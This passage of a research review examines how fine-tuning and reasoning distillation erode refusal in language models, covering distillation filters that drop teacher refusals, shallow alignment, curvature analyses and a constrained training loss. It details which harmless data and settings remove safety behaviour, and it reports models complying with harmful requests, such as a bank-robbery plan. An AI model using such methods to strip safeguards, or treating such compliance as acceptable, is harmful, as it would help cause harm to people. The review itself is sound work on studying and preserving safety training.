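The absence of harmful requests can't be the whole cause, because GSM8K and MedQA also contain none, and training on them usually leaves refusal intact. It may still be necessary for refusal to weaken. Adding some harmful requests with refusals to the training data often prevents most of the damage, which suggests that distillation makes the model more compliant with harmful requests only when nothing in the data counteracts that effect.

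The exception in OLMo-2-13B is too large to dismiss as noise. All three GSM8K runs raised its compliance with harmful requests by 23 to 35 points, more than any of its Code-Alpaca runs did. Whether a dataset is safe therefore also depends on the starting checkpoint. Cao and colleagues don't explain why OLMo-2-13B differs.

The GSM8K results are also limited as evidence about distillation, because the GSM8K solutions are a few lines long and contain no reasoning traces like those DeepSeek-R1 produces. Cao and colleagues also trained all their GSM8K and MedQA models with LoRA. When they updated all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B on Alpaca, harmful compliance averaged 79%, compared with 47% under LoRA. Full fine-tuning might also do more damage than LoRA on GSM8K and MedQA, but they did not test this.

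### Open instructions, narrow tasks and the form of the answer

Cao and colleagues divide the datasets into instruction datasets, which are open-ended and have no single right answer, and task datasets, which have checkable answers such as a number or an option letter. They took this division from *Do as I do (Safely)* (Eiras, Petrov and colleagues, 2024). Eiras and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 7B on seven task datasets, including GSM8K, and concluded that someone using the usual prompt format was unlikely to produce a harmful model by accident. *DataRx* (2026) reports experiments suggesting that their study underestimates the risk.

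Checkable answers are probably not what protects refusal. Eiras and colleagues also had a language model rewrite each task example as an imperative instruction with a fully worded response. In another variant, they added a template with an instruction to be absolutely obedient. With changes like these, they could consistently make the fine-tuned model more harmful while it still did reasonably well on the task. The underlying questions and answers were the same, and the data still contained no harmful requests.

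The form of the examples could matter because a harmful request usually looks like an ordinary instruction. "Explain how to pick a lock" resembles "Explain how to bake bread" much more than it resembles a word problem about apples. A model that learns a new way of responding to word problems can limit it to word problems, but a model that learns a new way of responding to "Explain how to" can't use the form of a request to separate harmful ones from harmless ones. This matches the second condition that Wang and colleagues identified. Llama-3.1-8B answered a request for instructions on robbing a bank with a numbered plan after Alpaca training, but still refused it after GSM8K training.

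In 2024, He and colleagues had already found reason to suspect numbered lists when they searched for the harmless examples that most weaken refusal. They computed the gradient of each Alpaca example over the first ten tokens of its answer, then ranked the examples by how closely this gradient matched the gradients of harmful answers and how little it matched those of refusals. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 examples at a time and tested it on 520 harmful requests, counting only the responses that the judge gave the top harmfulness score.

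| 100 training examples | Harmful compliance rate |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0% |
| Alpaca, lowest-ranked | 3.8% |
| Alpaca, random | 13.0% |
| Alpaca, random lists | 39.4% |
| Alpaca, random maths | 56.3% |
| Alpaca, random, answers rewritten as lists | 55.5% |
| Alpaca, highest-ranked | 66.5% |
| Openly harmful examples | 65.8% |

The highest-ranked harmless examples weakened refusal as much as openly harmful ones did, while an equal number of the lowest-ranked examples from the same dataset had almost no effect. The ranking worked only because it took refusals into account. When He and colleagues ranked examples only by their similarity to harmful answers, the bottom 100 weakened refusal slightly more than the top 100.

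The rewriting experiment gives the clearest evidence of the effect of format. He and colleagues took 100 random examples and turned the answers into lists, for instance by putting "1." at the start. Harmful compliance after training rose from 13.0% to 55.5%, though the questions were unchanged and the content of the answers was much the same. They suggest that such examples may teach the model to begin with something like "1. The first step is" instead of something like "I'm sorry", which would make this a case of shallow alignment.

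He and colleagues' results for maths are harder to reconcile with later work. Training on 100 random GSM8K problems gave a harmful compliance rate of 41.0%, while Eiras and colleagues found no comparable damage from the full GSM8K training set in the same family of models, and most of Cao and colleagues' models were unaffected. The 41.0% is an average of five runs that varied widely (standard deviation 17.5 points). He and colleagues also found that smaller batches tended to do more damage, so the training settings probably account for some of the disagreement. Their experiments used chat models from 2023 and 2024, and the newer models that Cao and colleagues tested may be more robust to short maths solutions, although OLMo-2-13B was not.

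Distillation data can have questions as narrow as those in GSM8K, but its answers begin with a long reasoning trace, a format that a student can use for any request. All 10,000 examples in Zhu and colleagues' AM-DeepSeek sample have such a trace, and the median output is 1,572 tokens long. Their 3B student's harmful compliance rose much less after training on MetaMathQA, which has step-by-step solutions but no marked traces, than after training on AM-DeepSeek. This is consistent with the trace causing much of the increase. But the two datasets also differ in subject and probably in answer length, and Zhu and colleagues caution that the comparison does not isolate the effect of the format.

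## Filters that discard the teacher's refusals

Distillation data can also lack refusals because the distiller removed them. Many distillers use rejection sampling, in which the teacher responds to each prompt several times, a program or another model checks the responses, and the student trains only on those that pass. The checks are meant to catch mistakes, but refusals usually fail them too. If some prompts are sensitive, meaning that a safety-trained model might refuse them whether or not they are harmful, the student trains on the teacher's answers to those prompts but not on its refusals.

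### What happens to a refusal at each step

A security exercise might ask a model to recover the password of an encrypted file. The distiller knows the password, so a program can check the model's answer. Suppose that in four attempts, the teacher refuses three times because the request looks like a break-in, and solves the exercise once.

The distiller first chooses prompts, usually preferring those whose answers a program can check. This excludes most openly harmful requests, such as a request for a phishing email, because they have no answer key. Sensitive prompts with a definite answer stay in, such as the password exercise or a question about a drug's toxic dose. Some distillers also select prompts by how another model responds to them. For the maths and science questions in OpenThoughts3, Guha and colleagues had a small OpenAI model answer each one directly and kept those with the longest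 responses. A refusal is short, so a question that this model refused would probably have been removed before reaching the teacher.

Next, the teacher writes several responses to each prompt, and no refusals have been discarded yet. For the password exercise, it writes three refusals and one solution. Sampling more responses makes it more likely that at least one is an answer.

The answer check then removes the refusals. For a maths problem, a program compares the response with a reference answer, and a refusal contains nothing to compare. The three refusals of the password exercise contain no password, so they fail as a wrong password would. A model judge doesn't help if its instructions have no category for refusals. The judge prompt in *DeepSeek-R1* allows only the verdicts "correct" and "incorrect", and "incorrect" includes any response that "completely deviates from the core of the question".

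Pipelines for agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps, instead check whether the task was completed. For example, a run may count as a success if the repaired program passes its tests. An agent that refuses the task leaves the program broken, so the pipeline records the same failure as for an agent that tried and failed.

After checking correctness, some pipelines also check format and length. In *ReThinker*, Tang, Cui and colleagues (2026) filter training data for a scientific research agent. They require a final result inside answer tags and discard runs with too few tool calls to resolve the question. A typical refusal has neither a tagged answer nor a tool call, so it would fail these checks even without the correctness check. They also remove examples in which the reasoning contradicts the output, which would probably exclude a trace that works towards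 a solution and then ends in a refusal. *RMSWeb* (2026), a recipe for web-browsing agents, keeps only successful runs of 3 to 30 steps, so it would discard an immediate refusal, which takes one step.

Some format checks let refusals through. DeepSeek removed reasoning traces with mixed languages, long paragraphs or code blocks, and a short, plain refusal would pass all three checks.

Deduplication that compares responses removes a larger share of refusals than of solutions, because refusals read much alike. If the pipeline compares prompts instead, it must choose among several responses to the same prompt. *ZGCM-1* (2026), which documents an open model for maths and search, keeps at most two runs per terminal task from each data source, preferring runs that passed the verifier and then more complete ones. If a teacher refused a task twice and solved it twice, this rule would drop both refusals.

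Some cleaning scripts delete refusals. *As Student Rollouts Continue, Visual Backdoors Keep Growing* (2026) used one to compare distillation methods fairly.

The password exercise appears once in the final dataset, with a working solution. If the teacher had refused all four times, the exercise would be missing. Either way, a reader of the dataset would see no sign that the teacher had refused.

Rejection sampling can also keep the teacher's refusals. In the general procedure that *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes, a reward model ranks the responses and the top ones go into the training data. A refusal can rank first if developers trained the reward model to score safety as well as helpfulness.

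### From an 80% refusal rate to none

A hypothetical example shows how strongly the filter can distort the teacher's behaviour. A distiller has 100,000 prompts, of which 2,000 are sensitive, and collects one response to each from the teacher. The teacher refuses 1,600 of the sensitive prompts and answers everything else. The filter keeps 60% of the answers and none of the refusals.

| Prompts | Before the filter | After the filter |
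|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, answered | 98,000 | 58,800 |
| Sensitive, answered | 400 | 240 |
| Sensitive, refused | 1,600 | 0 |

The student trains on 240 sensitive prompts, all of which the teacher answered. The teacher refuses 80% of sensitive prompts, but in the training data it appears never to refuse them.

In general, if the teacher refuses a share $\rho$ of the sensitive prompts, and the filter keeps a share $k_R$ of refusals and $k_A$ of answers, the refusal rate in the filtered data is

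$$\rho' = \frac{\rho\,k_R}{\rho\,k_R + (1-\rho)\,k_A}$$

If the filter removes every refusal ($k_R = 0$), the refusal rate in the filtered data, $\rho'$, is zero, even for a teacher that refuses 99% of the time. If the filter keeps refusals and answers at the same rate, the refusal rate stays at the original 80%. If it keeps 5% of the refusals, 80 refusals and 240 answers remain, a refusal rate of 25%.

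Sampling several responses per prompt makes the distortion larger. Suppose that each response to a sensitive prompt independently has an 80% chance of being a refusal and a 12% chance of being an answer that passes the filter. With four samples per prompt, the chance of getting at least one such answer is $1 - 0.88^4$, or 40%, and with 16 samples it is 87%. With 16 samples, the dataset would contain answers to about 1,740 of the 2,000 sensitive prompts, although the teacher still refuses 80% of the time. Real refusals are not independent, and a teacher may refuse some prompts every time, so extra samples would add nothing for those prompts. For prompts that it refuses only sometimes, extra samples make it more likely that the dataset will include an answer.

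This selection is worse for refusal than having no sensitive prompts. Data without sensitive prompts fits the rules "always answer" and "answer unless the request is harmful" equally well. If even a few of the 240 answered prompts are harmful, the filtered data favors "always answer".

Training also pushes against refusal much more strongly on these prompts, because the push is proportional to the refusal's current probability. Suppose the student would begin a refusal with probability 0.5 on each of the 240 sensitive prompts and 0.0001 on each of the 58,800 ordinary ones. These probabilities sum to 120 for the sensitive prompts and about 6 for the ordinary ones, so 0.4% of the data would supply about 95% of the initial push against refusing. This is a rough estimate, since it covers only the first token and the push fades as the student learns to answer.

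The filter also removes evidence of how the teacher distinguishes requests it should refuse from similar ones it can answer. A teacher might explain how a poison affects the body but refuse to explain how to give it to someone unnoticed. A student trained on both responses could learn the difference. After filtering, only the explanation remains, so the data no longer shows that the other request should be refused.

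Wang and colleagues found that training a model to answer harmless prompts it would have refused can also make it more willing to answer harmful ones. The student's refusal of harmful requests could therefore weaken even if the teacher answered only the harmless prompts among the 2,000.

The 2% share of sensitive prompts is invented, and the true share in a dataset of competition maths is probably close to zero. Developers who distill models rarely report how many of the responses they discarded were refusals, so the size of the effect in real datasets is unknown.

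### Filters in published recipes

DeepSeek trained the student models on about 800,000 samples, in two parts with different filters. For the reasoning part, DeepSeek sampled several responses per prompt and kept only the correct ones, about 600,000. A refusal was very unlikely to pass this filter, but there may have been few to discard, because the responses came from a checkpoint that had completed only the first stage of reinforcement learning, and DeepSeek introduced its safety reward in the second.

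The other 200,000 samples come partly from the training data of DeepSeek's earlier chat model. Any refusals that the students saw were most likely among these samples, but *DeepSeek-R1* does not say whether they contain any, and its breakdown of the whole set by subject has no category for safety. DeepSeek had 12,000 questions about harmlessness, but it used them in the teacher's reinforcement learning, which the students did not go through.

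The OpenThoughts datasets use different filters. For OpenThoughts-114K, Guha and colleagues checked the maths, code and puzzle answers but not the science answers. OpenThoughts2 mixes about 600,000 checked samples with 200,000 unchecked ones. For OpenThoughts3, they dropped the answer check because it had shown little benefit in their experiments. On maths data, students averaged 41.6 on reasoning benchmarks after training on a random half of the teacher's answers, and 40.0 after training on answers verified by a GPT model. A refusal by the teacher could therefore remain in OpenThoughts3 if its question had passed the earlier selection by response length.

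Filtering by success is more firmly established for agents. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues, 2026) calls it a standard method and notes that the developers of SWE-smith, a large collection of software engineering runs, used it to discard about 61% of the runs. *Marathoner* (2026) used Kimi K3 as the teacher on 53,000 tasks, each in three agent programs, and kept only runs that passed every unit test. That left 40,820 runs, about a quarter of the total if each program attempted each task once. For research agents, *OffSeeker* (2026) removed runs with tool errors, bad formatting, wrong answers or low overall quality, leaving 33,000.

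Most of the discarded runs are probably ordinary failures, since few software tasks would provoke a refusal. But these pipelines record refusals and failed attempts the same way, so their published totals can't show how many were refusals.

Slinko and colleagues propose keeping the failed runs and skipping only their bad steps. A critic model labels each step, and the student does not train on steps labelled "harmful", meaning harmful to the task, such as an edit that introduces a bug. If the task were to write malware, a refusal would probably count as a harmful step. The refusal would stay in the data as context, but the student would not learn to produce it.

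Other recipes allow refusals. *JoyInside-VLM-Agent* (2026), on agents that operate physical products, treats a valid refusal as a legitimate end to an interaction and includes appropriate refusals in the fine-tuning data. Many of these may concern things that a product cannot do rather than harmful requests. Still, the recipe shows that a filter can judge whether a refusal was appropriate instead of counting every refusal as a failure. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) tells its filtering model that an honest stop at an unresolved obstacle may still be a useful demonstration. This could keep a refusal in the training data, though the instruction seems to be meant for technical obstacles.

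*ZGCM-1* keeps unsuccessful runs and labels them. Its terminal data contain 22,309 runs, of which 6,561 (29%) failed. Developers can train a student model on all the runs or only on the successful ones, so they decide after data collection whether to include the teacher's refusals. They can also inspect the runs they leave out.

These examples do not show how common each kind of filter is. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the practical details of rejection sampling as poorly documented, and developers of commercial models publish even less about their data.

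### Whether the filter changes the student

No published experiment appears to compare refusal in students trained with and without such a filter, so the effect on students is inferred from how the filters work.

Researchers have compared the skill of students trained with and without such filters. Slinko and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter coding model on 5,000 successful runs, and again on those runs plus 5,000 failed ones. The model trained only on successful runs solved 30.9% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, and the other solved 28.5%. Guha and colleagues trained students on OpenThoughts-114K with and without its answer check. The check lowered the 7B student's average reasoning score from 45.0 to 41.9 and raised the 32B student's from 62.1 to 64.5. Neither team reports how often the paired students refused harmful requests. Running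 HarmBench on the two 7B students would be an easy first test, but a small difference would prove little because the teacher probably refused very few of the dataset's maths and coding questions.

Two indirect results suggest that a small number of refusals in the training data can affect how often a model refuses. In *Refusal Tokens* (2024), adding about 2,000 refusals to roughly 200,000 ordinary training conversations, or about 1% of the data, raised a model's refusal rate on a set of harmless time-related questions from 12.1% to 66.8%. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned chat models with suppressed refusal on general data in which an estimated 0.1% of the responses were refusals. The models' average refusal rate on harmful requests rose from 6% to 61%. Measuring how much of that recovery the refusals caused would require fine-tuning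 on the same data without them.

Evidence from existing students suggests that the filter is not the main reason they lose refusal. The developers of s1.1 kept wrong solutions in the data, so no correctness check removed refusals, yet s1.1-7B still lost most of its refusal. OpenThinker3-7B, which was trained on unchecked answers, also ended up more harmful than OpenThinker-7B, whose training answers Guha and colleagues had mostly checked. If discarded refusals were the main problem, OpenThinker-7B should be the more harmful of the two. This comparison is weaker evidence than the s1.1 result because the two OpenThinker datasets also differ in size, teacher and questions.

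The filter could still weaken refusal when the prompts cover more than maths. Maths data contains almost no refusals to discard, but data from general chat and security tasks for agents may contain many. A student distilled on the filtered data could lose its tendency to refuse both as a side effect of training and because it was trained directly on answers to sensitive prompts.

A proper test would start with one set of teacher responses that includes refusals. Researchers would train one student on only the correct answers and another on the same answers plus the refusals, with equal amounts of training. Comparing a student trained on all runs with one trained on only the successful runs would not be enough, because failed runs also contain mistakes, which could affect the student in other ways. The labelled failures in the *ZGCM-1* data could be a starting point if they include enough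 refusals and someone separates these from the rest.

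## Refusal that depends on the first few tokens

Distillation data lacks refusals, so nothing protects refusal during training. That doesn't explain why so little training can remove it. About 1,000 examples were enough for s1.1-7B. According to the shallow-alignment explanation, the original safety training made refusal depend mainly on how a response begins. If so, any training that changes how responses begin could weaken refusal, whatever the subject of the training data.

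### From fixed openings to shallow alignment

The idea grew out of 2023 work on benign fine-tuning. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* tested two chat models on 330 harmful requests after training them for a single pass on ordinary instruction data. After training on Alpaca, the share of responses that GPT-4 gave the top harmfulness score rose from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2-7B-Chat and from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally made the damage worse, but more passes through the data did not necessarily.

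Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) proposed an explanation in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They noticed that refusals nearly always begin the same way. On a set of harmful requests, Llama-2-7B-Chat began its responses with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and a Gemma chat model began with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time.

They then forced pretrained models, which had no safety training, to begin their responses with such phrases. The pretrained Llama-2-7B normally gave harmful responses to 68.6% of the requests. When its response had to begin with "I apologize", the rate fell to 14.4%, and with "I apologize, but I cannot" it fell to 2.1%. A pretrained model is already likely to continue a refusal once it has begun. Safety training can therefore make a model look safe just by making these openings more likely.

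When Qi and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B-Chat the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it went on to give a harmful response 42.1% of the time. With 40 tokens, the rate was 57.0%.

To measure how deep the effect of safety training goes, they compared each chat model with its pretrained counterpart one token at a time. They took harmful requests $x$ with harmful answers $y$ and computed the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models' predictions for token $k$:

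$$D_k = \sum_v \pi_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\log \frac{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}$$

$\pi_{\text{aligned}}$ and $\pi_{\text{base}}$ are the probabilities that the chat model and the pretrained model assign to each vocabulary token $v$, given the request and the first $k-1$ tokens of the harmful answer. The divergence is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities.

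Suppose, for simplicity, that a model can only refuse or answer. At the first token, the chat model refuses with probability 0.98 and the pretrained model with probability 0.05, which gives a divergence of 2.84. Once the text already contains "Step 1: Gather", the probabilities might be 0.06 and 0.05, and the divergence is only 0.001. In both Llama-2 and Gemma, Qi and colleagues found that the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than over later ones, so the chat models continued a harmful answer in much the same way as models without safety training.

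"Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep" calls this dependence on the first few tokens shallow safety alignment and attributes it to how developers train refusal. People who write example refusals refuse from the first words, so the training data contains almost no responses that begin to give harmful instructions and then stop. In reinforcement learning, a model that has already learned to open with a refusal almost never starts a harmful answer, so it is almost never penalized for continuing one.

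### How a small shift can undo a refusal

The first token matters so much because the rest of the response tends to follow from it, and a fairly small change in the model's scores can switch it from refusal to compliance. This change is convenient to measure in log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability that the response opens with a refusal. If $p$ is 0.98, the log-odds are about 3.9. Training that lowers them by 4, to about −0.1, reduces $p$ to about 0.47.

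The same shift has very different effects on different requests:

| Initial probability of a refusal opening | After a shift of 2 | After a shift of 4 | After a shift of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 55% | 14% | 2% |
| 98% | 87% | 47% | 11% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 71% |

In a test of requests that the model refuses 98% of the time, a shift of 2 would barely show up, but a shift of 6 would remove most of the refusals. Two students that changed by only moderately different amounts could therefore have quite different harmful compliance rates. The table also shows why a low harmful compliance rate before training is a poor guide to robustness. A model that opens with a refusal 98% of the time looks almost the same in a test of 300 requests as one that does so 99.9% of the time, but after a shift of 4, the first would refuse about half the time and the second almost always.

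### Why harmless answers change the opening

Harmless training data can cause such a shift because its answers often begin differently from the model's own. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on two harmless tasks, summarising dialogues and turning questions into SQL (a database query language). The gradients were much larger for the first few tokens of the answer than for the rest. The chat model gave a very high probability to opening a helpful response with a phrase such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", whereas the training answers began with the summary or query itself.

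Most of the loss of refusal came while these gradients were large. On the dialogue data, harmful compliance rose from 1.5% to 22.1% in the first 10 weight updates, then only to 25.5% after more than 600. On the SQL data, it was 13.6% after 10 updates and 14.9% at the end. Qi and colleagues hypothesize that the large updates to "Sure" also disturbed "I cannot", which occupies the same position, but the timing alone doesn't prove this.

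Reasoning distillation changes how the response opens in every training example. A chat model usually starts a maths answer by restating the problem or setting out the solution, whereas a reasoning model starts with a trace, which might open with "Okay, so I need to find". Because the student learns this kind of opening at the same position in every example, the updates for it reinforce one another, while the updates for particular numbers and formulas vary from problem to problem.

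Suppose the starting checkpoint opens 0.1% of its answers to maths questions with the thinking phrase, and training raises this to 90%, an increase of 9.1 in log-odds. Suppose also that before training, the checkpoint opens its response to a harmful request with a refusal 98% of the time and with the thinking phrase 0.1% of the time. The refusal rate would fall to about 10% if the whole shift carried over to that request, but would stay near 90% if only half of it did.

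But a student that opens with "Okay" has not yet complied, because it can still refuse later in the trace or in the final response. The shallow-alignment explanation therefore needs a second step to apply to distillation. The student reaches the point where it might refuse after hundreds of tokens of its own reasoning, in a context that the original safety training probably never covered. If that training taught the model to refuse only at the start, little of it may carry over to the end of a trace. This is similar to supplying the first tokens of a harmful answer, although a neutral phrase such as "Okay, so" commits the student to much less.

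### 100 harmless examples

In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (September 2026), Guo, Chen and colleagues studied how quickly refusal can disappear. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 100 random Alpaca examples, which took only 25 weight updates. They also made two safer versions of each model by first training one copy on 256 safety examples and another on about 10,000. Neither version answered any of the harmful requests in HEx-PHI before the harmless Alpaca training.

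The table gives harmful compliance rates in percent. "Full" means that training updated all the weights.

| Starting checkpoint | Before | 100 examples, full | 100 examples, LoRA | 5,000 examples, full | 5,000 examples, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 6.2 | 75.4 | 2.4 | 71.2 | 44.8 |
| with 256 safety examples | 0 | 85.7 | 24.5 | 74.8 | 58.8 |
| with 10,000 safety examples | 0 | 59.6 | 11.0 | 67.6 | 31.2 |
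| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 7.3 | 63.6 | 4.5 | 57.9 | 9.1 |
| with 256 safety examples | 0 | 72.4 | 0.1 | 69.4 | 21.2 |
| with 10,000 safety examples | 0 | 67.5 | 2.5 | 57.6 | 16.7 |

Neither 10,000 explicit refusals nor a different training method made refusal durable. Guo and colleagues trained another version of Llama with direct preference optimisation, which teaches a model to prefer one response over another. That version went from 0% to 67.0% after the same 100 examples.

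Full fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's harmful compliance rate by 56 points, while LoRA lowered it slightly. The training method could therefore explain much of the large gap between students that started from this checkpoint, since the developers of s1.1 updated all the weights and Zhu and colleagues used LoRA. However, these results come from training on Alpaca data, and LoRA offered less protection as the number of examples grew.

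These training runs were also fairly harsh and lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 14 points. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025) reports that specially selected harmless examples did the most harm in sets of 50 to 100, with batch sizes between 10 and 20. Guo and colleagues used 100 examples and a batch size of 20, so 85.7% is probably close to a worst case for harmless data.

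A follow-up test supports the shallow-alignment explanation. Guo and colleagues made the damaged Llama models begin their responses with a refusal phrase such as "I'm sorry", without changing any weights. The harmful compliance rate fell from 85.7% to 34.9% in the version with 256 safety examples, and from 59.6% to 2.1% in the version with 10,000. The second model had kept most of what it needed to refuse and had mainly lost the tendency to start refusing. The first model still gave a harmful answer to about a third of the requests after apologizing, so a missing opening can't be the whole explanation. Retraining on only ten safety examples also brought both model families back to 0% harmful compliance after the 100-example runs, and 50 were enough after the 5,000-example runs.

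### Curvature and the final layer

Guo and colleagues also looked for the change inside the weights. They describe refusal as routing, in which the model's earlier layers represent a request as harmful and its later layers turn that representation into a refusal or an answer. On this view, harmless training damages the step in the later layers.

Their main tool is the Fisher information matrix, which estimates how sensitive a behaviour is to changes in the weights. For each harmful request $x_i$ paired with a refusal $y_i$, they compute the gradient $g_i$ of the refusal's log-probability with respect to one block of weights. They then average over the $N$ requests:

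$$\hat F = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i g_i^{\top}, \qquad \text{change in refusal} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^{\top} \hat F\, \Delta\theta$$

Here $\Delta\theta$ is a small change in the weights. The largest eigenvalue of $\hat F$, called the sharpness, gives the effect of a step in the most sensitive direction. If the sharpness doubles, a step of the same size in that direction disturbs refusal twice as much.

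For refusal, this sensitivity is concentrated in a few directions. Before the extra safety training, the top direction accounted for an average of 49% of the measured curvature, compared with 27% for SciQ, a set of science questions. In one of the last layers, the shares were 72% and 22%. The safety training then lowered the sharpness for refusal by about a factor of 100 in most layers. Training on 100 harmless Alpaca examples then raised the sharpness of the final layer's output matrix for refusal by a factor of 11.2. In a model that Guo and colleagues had trained on SciQ, the same kind of training raised the sharpness for science questions by a factor of only 1.2.

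The 11.2-fold rise in sharpness may be partly a result of the lost refusals rather than their cause. The gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to its own score is one minus its probability. If the probability of a refusal opening falls from 0.98 to 0.47, this gradient rises from 0.02 to 0.53, and the measured sharpness rises with it. The same arithmetic could explain why safety training, which makes refusals more likely, lowered the sharpness. It doesn't explain why the sharpness rose in the last layers and kept falling in the middle ones, so where the sharpness changed is better evidence for the routing account than how much it changed.

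High sharpness at the end of training also can't explain why the first few updates did so much damage, because the safety-trained models were flat before the harmless training began and became sharp only afterwards. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) offers a theory of how a model moves from flat to sharp regions. It proposes that harmless training at first avoids the few sensitive directions, but the curvature of its own loss gradually steers it into them, so the loss of alignment grows with the fourth power of training time. A tenth of the way through training, the loss of alignment would then be one ten-thousandth of its final value. Qi and colleagues saw most of the damage in the first 10 of more than 600 updates, which is hard to reconcile with the theory, although a harmful compliance rate and a loss need not grow at the same rate.

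Guo and colleagues then examined the activations at the position where the model chooses its first token, using a logit lens, which converts the activations after each layer to token scores as if that layer were the last. For each layer, they subtracted the highest score among a set of compliance tokens from the highest score among a set of refusal tokens. In the safety-trained Llama, the top refusal score overtook the top compliance score in the late layers. In the fine-tuned Llama, the refusal score still rose through the middle and late layers, but the compliance score rose earlier and went higher, so the refusal signal was no longer strong enough to determine the first token.

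The logit lens only reads a model's activations, so the researchers also changed them by activation patching, which means copying activations from one model into another. They ran the safety-trained and fine-tuned models on the same harmful request and replaced the output of one layer in the fine-tuned model with the safety-trained model's output at that layer. Patching the final layer removed 96.9% of the difference in refusal margin between the two models. Copying activations in the other direction made the safety-trained model favour compliance.

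The 96.9% is less impressive than it sounds, because only a normalisation and the conversion to token scores follow the final layer, so copying that layer's output will almost inevitably copy the choice of first token. The patches at earlier layers are more informative. The effect of patching grew with depth and became dominant only at the final layer, which suggests that much of the damage happens late in the network. Guo and colleagues measured only the first token's margin, so the result doesn't show whether the patched model would have gone on to write a full refusal. It also doesn't settle whether the internal basis of refusal survives, which is a question for probe studies.

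### Does the choice of examples matter?

The main alternative to this account is gradient conflict, the idea that a few unusual examples in a harmless dataset cause most of the loss of refusal because their gradients oppose it. The original evidence came from He et al., who ranked Alpaca examples and found that fine-tuning on the lowest-ranked 100 barely weakened refusal in Llama-2-7B-Chat.

Guo and colleagues repeated the comparison on Llama-3.1-8B, using two methods to select the examples with the least conflict. One method is based on He and colleagues' work, and the other is from *Benign Samples Matter!*. The table shows harmful compliance in percent after training on 100 examples.

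| Starting checkpoint | Random examples | Least conflict, first method | Least conflict, second method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 76.2 | 52.7 | 66.7 |
| with 256 safety examples | 83.0 | 54.2 | 61.8 |
| with 10,000 safety examples | 63.4 | 54.6 | 70.6 |

They conclude that random, high-conflict and low-conflict examples all cause comparable damage, and that conflict is therefore not the primary cause. The results support a weaker claim, that conflict affects how much refusal a model loses, but harmless training can remove most of it even when the examples aren't selected for conflict. Avoiding conflict reduced the damage by 9 to 29 points in five of the six comparisons, but every model still answered more than half the harmful requests.

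This also may not be a fair test of the gradient-conflict account. Guo and colleagues describe their first method as ranking examples only by their similarity to harmful answers, and the ranking by He and colleagues had failed when it didn't also compare examples with refusals. A ranking that included refusals might have selected 100 Alpaca examples that damage Llama-3.1-8B much less.

Still, He and colleagues' own measurements suggest that resemblance to harmful data doesn't fully explain why training on a dataset weakens refusal. The gradients of random examples pointed slightly away from those of harmful answers, with an average cosine similarity of −0.04, but training on the random examples still weakened refusal. GSM8K had a similarity of only 0.01 but weakened refusal about as much as lists, which had 0.05.

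Gradient conflict and shallow alignment also overlap. He and colleagues computed gradients over only the first ten tokens of each answer, so their ranking measured how an example changes the opening. Nearly every example in distillation data begins with a trace, so there may be few low-conflict examples to select.

### Holding the opening in place

If changes to the opening cause the loss of refusal, preventing those changes should preserve it. Qi and colleagues tested this with a modified training loss that multiplies the usual gradient for token $t$ by a weight:

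$$w_t = 2\,\sigma\!\left(\beta_t \log \frac{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, and $\beta_t$ sets the strength of the constraint. The weight starts at 1 and shrinks as the model gives the training token more probability than the original chat model did. If that probability rises from 5% to 60%, the weight drops to about 0.01 with $\beta_t = 2$, which nearly stops learning at that position, but only to 0.88 with $\beta_t = 0.1$. Qi and colleagues used 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest.

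The constraint has no effect until training has changed the model, so they combined it with a warm-up, which raises the learning rate gradually over the first 10 updates. They also tried the warm-up alone, and a weak constraint of 0.1 on all tokens. The table gives harmful compliance rates in percent for Llama-2-7B-Chat, which started at 1.5%.

| Training data | Ordinary fine-tuning | Warm-up only | Weak constraint on all tokens | Strong constraint on first five tokens |
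|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9 | 89.4 | 86.2 | 4.6 |
| Dialogue summaries | 23.4 | 3.8 | 3.9 | 3.2 |
| SQL queries | 15.4 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.2 |
| GSM8K | 3.3 | 2.9 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

This is strong causal evidence for harmful data, because restricting five tokens prevented nearly all the damage, while neither the warm-up nor the weak constraint did. On harmless data, the warm-up alone worked almost as well as the full method. Without the warm-up, constraining the first tokens protected refusal on the SQL data (2.0%) but not on the dialogue data (23.1%). The harmless results therefore show that large early updates cause the damage. They may do so through the opening tokens, whose gradients are largest, but slowing all learning at the start also protects refusal.

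The GSM8K result is also hard to explain this way. GSM8K solutions also start with the working, not "Sure", but training on them lowered Llama-2's refusal rate by less than two points. An unfamiliar opening is evidently not enough to weaken refusal. Here too, the model may have learned to use the new style only for word problems.

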